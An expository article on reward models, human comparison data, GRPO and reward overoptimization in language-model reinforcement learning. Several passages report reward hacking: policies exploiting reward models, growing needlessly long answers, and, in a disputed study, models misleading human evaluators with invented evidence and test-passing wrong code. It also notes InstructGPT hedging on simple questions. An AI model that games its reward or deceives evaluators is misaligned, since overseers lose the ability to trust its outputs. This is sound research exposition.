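# Reward models and fixed teacher models as supervision for language-model reinforcement learning, and the limits on scaling them

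## What reinforcement learning needs from a source of supervision

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict text, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a document but answers questions poorly, so they train it further in stages that are together called post-training. In some of these stages, the model imitates answers that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

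Reinforcement learning for language models became widely known with ChatGPT, which was trained on grades derived from people's choices between pairs of answers. This version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares it with a newer version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. The two methods are nearly the same except for where the grades come from. How much a model can gain from training depends largely on how many grades the source can provide and how trustworthy they remain once the model has changed.

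### The training loop

In each training step, the model samples several complete answers, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. A supervisor gives each rollout a numerical reward. An optimizer then changes the model's weights slightly, and the updated model answers the next batch.

The model being trained is called the policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general theory, in which a policy is a rule that assigns to each state of an environment a probability distribution over actions. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In Lambert's thermostat example, the state is the room's temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Language-model training usually uses a simpler version, in which the state is the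 prompt, the action is the whole answer, and one reward arrives at the end. Here, the policy is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The optimizer cannot try every answer and keep the best. It works from the sampled ones, with a rule called the policy gradient:

change in weights ∝ (how good the answer was) × (the direction in weight space that makes that answer more probable)

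The second factor comes from differentiating the model's own token probabilities, so supervision enters only through the first. A positive value there makes the answer more likely, a negative value makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. The supervisor doesn't have to know the right answer or explain what went wrong, and training doesn't require differentiating through its judgement, so a person, a compiler or another neural network can fill the role.

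Reinforcement learning can work with a single score for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. The simplest methods apply that score equally to every token, so when a solution contains an error but recovers and ends correctly, they reinforce the error along with the rest. For finer supervision, a scorer can grade each step of the reasoning, or a teacher model can grade every token using the reverse KL divergence.

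### Scores relative to a group

A raw score is a poor guide to the size of an update. If every answer to an easy prompt earns 1, raw scores make all of them more likely, even though none scored better than the others. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the policy's average score on that prompt, corrects this. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better a rollout scored than that average. A suitable baseline removes much of the noise from the update without changing its expected direction.

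Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method of the first chatbots, estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which drops that network. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

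Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets two answers right. Each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Right answers are 0.75 above the mean and wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, about 0.433. (This divides by the number of attempts, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); code that divides by one fewer gives slightly smaller advantages.) Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The two upward pushes and six downward pushes sum to zero.

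If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. Lambert treats dividing by the standard deviation as a trade-off. It gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. But the model may have the most to learn from hard prompts with a single success.

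The formula also determines which errors in a grader matter. Adding a constant to all eight scores or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, so a scorer that is uniformly too generous does no harm. Only the order and relative spacing of the scores within the group matter. As a result, small differences in score can produce advantages as large as big differences do. If a reward model gives two answers 0.71 and six answers 0.70, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, even if the hundredth of a point is noise. A supervisor that cannot tell the answers apart but still gives them slightly different scores therefore produces full-size updates in a meaningless direction.

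### When all the scores agree

If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that implementations then set the advantage to zero, and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The computer time used to generate and grade the eight answers is wasted.

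How often this happens depends on how hard the prompt is for the current policy. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the probability that G attempts all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to choose which prompts to use for rollouts. With eight attempts, the probability is under 1% at p = 0.5, 10% at p = 0.25, and 66% at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95.

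Real runs are often at those extremes. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyzed the logs of a run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with groups of eight answers. Of 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.77%) produced groups with identical rewards, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. The model generated more than 46 million tokens in answers whose rewards gave it no training signal.

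One fix is to discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, did this with a model of 32 billion parameters. Adding the filter raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any of the system's changes, though the filter was added last and built on the others. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering neglects hard prompts. If the policy seldom solves a problem, the group will nearly always be uniform and be discarded, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead samples more attempts where successes are rare. On a prompt with p = 0.05, going from 8 attempts to 64 cuts the chance of a group with no successes from 66% to about 4%, but requires eight times as many verdicts.

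So a supervisor has to find real differences among the policy's current answers. As the policy improves, crude errors disappear and the remaining differences get finer. With an exact checker, the difficulty shows up as groups of answers that all get the same score, and the remedy is harder prompts or more attempts. A learned scorer will usually still give answers different scores, but the training logs alone cannot show whether those differences are real.

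### How far the policy moves, and whose answers it learns from

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as P puts more probability on outcomes that are unlikely under Q. Suppose a model initially gives two answers 50% probability each, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The trained model's divergence from the starting point is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 using natural logarithms. In the other direction it is 0.51, so the order of the two distributions matters. A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so in practice the trainer estimates the divergence from tokens the policy has sampled.

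Training from human feedback usually maximizes the average reward minus a multiple, β, of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A large β keeps the model close to where it began. *DeepSeekMath* describes this penalty as the standard guard against training too hard on an imperfect reward model, and set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning models, used 0.001 and updated the reference point to the latest policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* removed the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Lambert finds the same decline in the penalty's use across reasoning work generally. Part of the reason is probably that this work has also switched from learned scorers to programs that check answers, which are harder to mislead.

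Training is on-policy when the current policy generated the answers in the batch, and off-policy when an older version or another model did. The policy gradient is derived for the on-policy case. Lambert writes that in practice nearly everyone trains slightly off-policy, because generation is slow and idle processors are expensive. DeepSeek's run sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 updates, so the policy had already changed fifteen times by the last update. PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they stop reinforcing a token once that ratio has moved too far in the desired direction.

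Going much further off-policy makes training less effective. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a small model on correct answers only, with the answers sampled either from the model as it stood before training or from the model as it changed during training. The two methods performed similarly at first, but sampling from the changing model later did clearly better on both test sets. Judgments of old answers therefore become less useful as training proceeds, and the grader has to be available throughout to judge new ones.

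### Why verdicts must be cheap

A modest experiment might run for 100 updates, with 32 prompts per update and 8 answers to each prompt. It would need 100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 judgments. An annotator who took one minute per answer would need about 427 hours, and training would pause between batches while the annotator worked.

Serious runs are far larger. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained purely by reinforcement learning, trained on 32 questions per step, with 16 attempts at each, for 10,400 steps. That makes 5.3 million verdicts, or about 44 working years for one person grading one a minute. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A program did the grading by comparing each final answer with a stored one, because no panel of people could have graded them all. Even the automatic checks, which included running code against test cases, were slow enough that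 the engineers ran them in parallel with other work to hide the delay.

### The sources, and four questions to ask of them

People can rate an answer or choose the better of two. A reward model is a network trained on such choices to give any answer a numerical score. A judge is a language model that grades answers in words or scores, sometimes after reasoning and sometimes using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A teacher is a model, usually stronger than the student being trained, whose token probabilities the student learns to imitate. A checker is a program that runs unit tests, matches an answer or verifies a proof. Supervision can also come from the model being trained, through the agreement among its answers, its confidence in them or its grades of its own work.

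Developers mix these sources of supervision. DeepSeek-R1's training used checkers for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. Another language model judged the 66,000 comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model.

Verdicts on a model's outputs require money and waiting time, as well as preparatory work such as collecting comparisons or writing test cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) separates the shortage of outside supervision, such as expert annotation, from limits on how many rollouts a developer can afford. The two trade off against each other. Generation is the main expense when the checker is free, but a verdict that requires a real experiment costs money every time.

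A supervisor's own ability may limit the quality of its verdicts. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model trained to replicate human reasoning cannot surpass the human examples. Grading limits a model less than demonstration does, because people can often recognize a good answer that they could not have written. But Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, expect human feedback to carry too little information for further progress once a model nears human level in a field. In the group calculation, this would mean that the grader can no longer rank the eight answers correctly.

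Reinforcement learning needs verdicts that stay accurate as the policy changes. A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote, and later policies write differently. A static supervisor is a reward model, judge or teacher whose weights and information stay fixed while the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model might not be enough for the current policy, and tried retraining it on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of the older data.

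A source of supervision needs to be hard for the policy to exploit. The reward is only a proxy for the quality that developers want, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, even when the score comes from a flaw in the proxy. This problem is separate from drift, in which a grader becomes less accurate because the policy's outputs are unfamiliar. Errors from drift alone can be random, whereas optimization favors errors that raise the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that neural reward models were vulnerable to such exploitation in large runs, so its developers did not use them for reasoning tasks. In the final stage of training, which ran for 1,700 steps, they used the preference-based reward only for the last 400 because they had found that longer exposure could lead the model to exploit it.

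## How human comparisons become a reward model, and what they cost

People cannot grade every rollout, so the developers of the first chatbots had people judge a sample of answers and trained a reward model to grade the rest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that a lot of later work copied. It was used to turn GPT-3, which could continue text but followed instructions poorly, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

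### From choices to scores

A labeller reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. Comparing is easier than rating because labellers don't have to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer doesn't have to be correct. If both answers are wrong, a model can still learn from which one is less wrong.

To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

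P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in favor of a gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model that produces these scores is itself a language model with one change. Developers remove the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and substitute a layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

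loss = −log P(the choice that the person made)

Suppose the model's score for a is one point higher than its score for b, which implies a 0.73 probability that the labeller chooses a. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chose a, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chose b. The gradient is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller didn't make. An agreeing label therefore widens the gap between the scores with a gradient of size 0.27, while a disagreeing label narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73.

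Suppose that 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 of them choose a. At a gap of 1, the 73 labels for a push the gap wider with a total of 73 × 0.27 = 19.7, and the 27 labels for the other answer push it narrower with 27 × 0.73 = 19.7, so the gap stays at 1. The score gap therefore reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, which can differ from how much better that answer is. A small flaw that everyone notices lowers a score more than a serious flaw that most people miss.

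The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all scores so that their labellers' own written answers averaged 0. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so nothing in the loss makes scores comparable across prompts. This does little harm in GRPO, which compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt.

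The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent. If a leads b by 1 and b leads c by 1, then a must lead c by 2. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 40 million comparisons, reports that real preferences are sometimes circular (a over b, b over c, c over a), particularly on subjective questions and near ties. A single score per answer can only approximate such preferences.

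### InstructGPT's data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt instead of judging single pairs. Ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model's 33,000 training prompts would have produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

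These comparisons overlap, since each answer in a group of nine appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. Processing all of a prompt's pairs together prevented the overfitting. It also took less compute, because the model then scored each answer only once.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy had 175 billion. It scored the policy's answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the team added a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

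### Price and speed

Published prices for human labels vary with the task and with what the estimate includes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used a commercial rate per 50 words and left out the cost of training annotators. *HRLAIF* (2024) priced comparisons in yuan, with three people labelling each pair. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) measured the actual cost of labels for a much simpler task, deciding whether a TikTok comment is hateful. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used the low end of an estimate based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. Its AI price covers writing the conversation as well as choosing between the answers.

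| Source | Item | Human price | AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Comparison of two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | Comparison of two answers | ¥6.3 | about ¥0.01 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Preference pair | $1.30 | $0.01–$0.02 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Hate-speech label | $0.083 | $0.001 |

The AI price for *HRLAIF* is its cost of ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 per nine-answer prompt divided by 36 pairs. AI labels were about ten times cheaper than human labels in the 2023 estimate and roughly 65 to 130 times cheaper in the 2026 ones. Whether they are as good as human labels depends on the judge.

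Labeling speed can be a tighter limit than price. Liu and colleagues report a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and each label took between ten seconds and five minutes. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At 2,500 a week, the whole team would have needed about ten weeks to produce the 25,600 verdicts for the modest training run in the previous section.

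Buying labels from a vendor brings other delays. Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers discard much of the early data while they and the vendor settle the instructions, and they have to book experts in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. The comparisons should also involve answers from the current model or a closely related one, so a team whose model isn't ready when the contract starts may pay for judgments of answers it no longer cares about. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

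Banerjee and colleagues measured how much three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters improved when trained on human or AI-generated preferences at matched budgets. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces the separate reward model by putting the policy's probabilities, relative to those of its starting point, into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on 769 human comparisons, which cost $1,000, left the models near where they had started on most tests. The same money would buy about 98,000 AI-generated pairs for the helpfulness task, but the gains from those had mostly leveled off after a few hundred dollars.

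Human data kept helping for longer than AI-generated data did. At 10,000 comparisons, which cost $13,000, it overtook the best result from AI-generated data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarization. One model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human comparisons and recovered only after about 6,000. A language model did all the judging and may have favored answers learned from other language models. In a check on 50 comparisons per task, however, this judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

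### Disagreement

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, which produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In Banerjee and colleagues' check, the two annotators agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of summary comparisons, where random choices would have agreed about 50% of the time.

Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose each label is an independent draw from the population of labellers. If every pair split people in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would imply a split of 84 to 16, and the best possible scorer, which always picks the majority's choice, would match 84% of individual labels. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the best possible scorer would match only about 73%. InstructGPT's reward model matched 72.4% of the labels from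 people whose other choices it had trained on, and 69.6% from people it had never seen. The model's accuracy may therefore have been close to the maximum possible.

More labels per pair would show which disagreements were mistakes and which were real differences of opinion, but Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once because of cost. Labelling each pair three times on the same budget would have cut the number of pairs by two thirds.

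Averaging over many labels removes random errors but not the preferences that labellers share, which the reward model learns as if they were quality. Lambert lists several, including preferences for long answers, particular formatting and flattery. Instructions to labellers can also create such a bias. OpenAI told its labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions. When a user asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned the labellers' preference for hedging.

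How a dataset obtains its preferences also matters. One human source that Banerjee and colleagues tried infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, though comments also gain votes for being funny or visible. All three models performed worse after training on it than before. Restricting the topics and filtering by score didn't close the gap with better human data.

### Answers that labellers cannot check

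Labellers can also agree on a wrong answer, and buying more of the same labels doesn't correct the error. In a well-known experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known right answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they tried one reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated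 the human evaluators, who mostly relied on a few easy tests of their own.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, with 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten. Correct judgments earned higher pay.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
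|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' outputs. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In their arguments, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

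In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the original study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the results. They argue that the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The before-and-after differences are therefore weak evidence about the effects of ordinary training from human feedback.

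The dispute doesn't affect the evaluators' error rate before training, because those outputs came from models that hadn't yet gone through the disputed stage. Given three minutes and two options, experienced readers misjudged about 40% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model would learn very little about correctness from labels of that quality. Chandna and colleagues also don't question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The Bradley–Terry loss gives a reason to expect such incentives, since an error that nobody notices doesn't lower an answer's score.

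### Stretching a small amount of human labor

Because labels are slow and expensive to collect, Liu and colleagues had people improve existing comparisons. They gathered 40 million pairs from over 40 public sources, nearly all with prompts or answers written by language models.

In the first stage, annotators checked a small set of pairs. Language models described each task and wrote guidelines for judging it. Annotators could search the web, have a model run code or ask a model for help, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled a larger set, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The team trained a reward model on these AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each mistake it made, they fetched up to eight similar pairs for the next round of labelling. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

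The second stage was automated. The team kept pairs whose existing labels agreed with the reward model and sent the rest to language models. They also filtered the pairs with another reward model, trained only on human-checked data. About 26 million pairs remained.

A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on these pairs, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks that test whether a scorer picks the better answer, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Choosing good pairs mattered far more than having many of them. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the earlier best.

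The human labels helped most when annotators had guidance and tools. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average from 71.0 by 0.4 points. Adding the descriptions and guidelines increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with search and other tools increased it to 3.2. In a related test, filtering by language models without human guidance added just 0.1. So a good part of the competence problem may come from annotators lacking guidance and tools, at least for questions that a search or a test run can settle. The project favored such questions, and annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The project offers less help with contested questions or with work that even a well-equipped annotator cannot check.

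Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, looked for free labels in users' follow-up messages to chatbots, because users often complain in their next message when a chatbot makes a mistake. The team had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To find more positive examples, the team counted relevant follow-up questions as a mild sign of satisfaction. The final dataset has 186,000 answers labeled on a four-level scale, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction.

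These labels rate single answers, so the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't apply. The reward model instead estimates the probabilities that the true level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus their sum, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Because every label uses the same scale, scores for different prompts are easier to compare. The model separated satisfying from unsatisfying answers across conversations much better than several conventional reward models did.

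Peng and colleagues compared their model mainly with reward models from 2024, and it matched or beat several of them. A comparison with *Skywork-Reward-V2* is harder on it. Both projects trained a scorer from the same 8-billion-parameter base, Qwen3, and reported accuracy on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Peng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (chat, safety and reasoning) | 86.0% | 93.7% |
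| RM-Bench, hard (the worse answer has the better style) | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| JudgeBench (difficult questions with right answers) | 66.0% | 73.4% |

The conversational labels nearly closed the gap in cases where style is misleading, with less than a hundredth as many examples. The reward model trained on them was also a useful grader during training. Peng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate fresh answers throughout a DPO run and used the reward model to choose the best and worst of each group of eight. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. With answers sampled before training began, the average rose only to 58.6.

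User feedback is sometimes wrong, because people often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The team used a language model to find and correct 572 such labels, a tiny share of the total. On a test of whether the 4-billion-parameter scorer rated proper refusals higher, the corrections raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on a test of whether it rated helpful answers to harmless requests higher, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the corrections had raised its scores for refusals in general, not just for proper ones.

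Conversations offer far more variety than a pool of 40 contractors. With the number of labels held constant, reward models trained on ten times as many users consistently performed better. But more users can't supply every missing judgment, because someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer. A user who misses a mistake will carry on with the conversation, which this method may count as mild approval.

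## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a fixed reward model

Once a reward model exists, grading another million answers takes little compute, so a developer can train the policy against it for as long as compute is available. At first the answers improve. After a certain point, further training keeps raising the reward model's scores (the proxy reward), but the answers get worse and the gold reward falls. This is called overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

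Training logs record only the proxy reward, which rises both before and after the turning point. Finding that point requires a second measure of quality that isn't used in training.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the founding measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" labeller. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 pairs of answers, labelling as preferred whichever answer the gold model scored higher. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

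They optimized the policy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means harder optimization, and the standard formula for how far the selected answers diverge from the policy's ordinary ones depends on n alone:

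KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0 for one answer, 1.4 for ten and 5.9 for a thousand. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold model's scores, measured from the starting policy's average, followed two simple laws:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a reflects how much the policy gains from optimization early on, and b reflects how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

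The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where its derivative, a − 2bd, is zero, and the peak gain is a²/(4b). For illustration, suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and an n of about 147. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative of the gain with respect to d, the square root of the KL divergence, is a − b·log d − b. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. With illustrative constants a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, which is a KL divergence of 7.4. It returns to zero at a KL divergence of about 55.

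Gao and colleagues chose the formula for their best-of-n law after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked and then declined at much higher KL divergences than with best-of-n sampling, so the same KL divergence doesn't indicate the same amount of optimization under the two methods. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores instead made the curves look much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

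Some of that extra divergence is unnecessary. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the largest reward gain possible for a given KL divergence. In tests on summarization and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short at every divergence tested. But at the highest divergence, best-of-n needed nearly 10,000 answers per prompt, which is too many for a deployed chatbot.

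Larger policies may exploit a reward model's flaws in fewer training steps, but not necessarily at a smaller KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy had less to gain because it started out better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall with language-model judges as the reward, but its 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near training step 130 and its 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320. The results are compatible, since a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps, but two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

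The gold model in these experiments can also be wrong. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000, it picked a description of how potholes damage passing vehicles, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, so they leave out any errors in the labels themselves, such as the wrong answers that human evaluators accept.

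### Why the gold reward falls

Part of the explanation is that selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in quality, and the other point comes from error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

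Noise of this kind makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but it can't make it fall, because a higher score still goes with higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the longer answer was better in every training comparison, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, until the added length makes them worse. The team had seen policies produce very long answers where short ones would have been better.

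The formula for the optimal policy shows why such errors matter more under harder optimization. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reward model overrates one answer by a single point and β = 1, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to a correctly scored one. Lowering β, which allows harder optimization, raises this factor to 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the loss of gold reward depends on the errors through this same exponential factor.

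### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

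Win rates rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. With loose constraints, models often did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results don't establish the logarithmic form. IPO was the least prone to decline.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference. This is probably because these methods use the policy's own probabilities as the reward model, so a small policy is also a small reward model.

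Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to a loss that leaves most answers unconstrained. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one label preferring the first to the second and one preferring the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the first two are equally likely, and it doesn't depend on the third. A policy can therefore minimize the loss by giving the first two 50% each, or by giving them 1% each and putting 98% on the third, which nobody has judged. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

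Ordinary training statistics were little help in detecting a decline in quality. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but they found no clean law for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Results improved with four times as much data but not with four passes over the same data.

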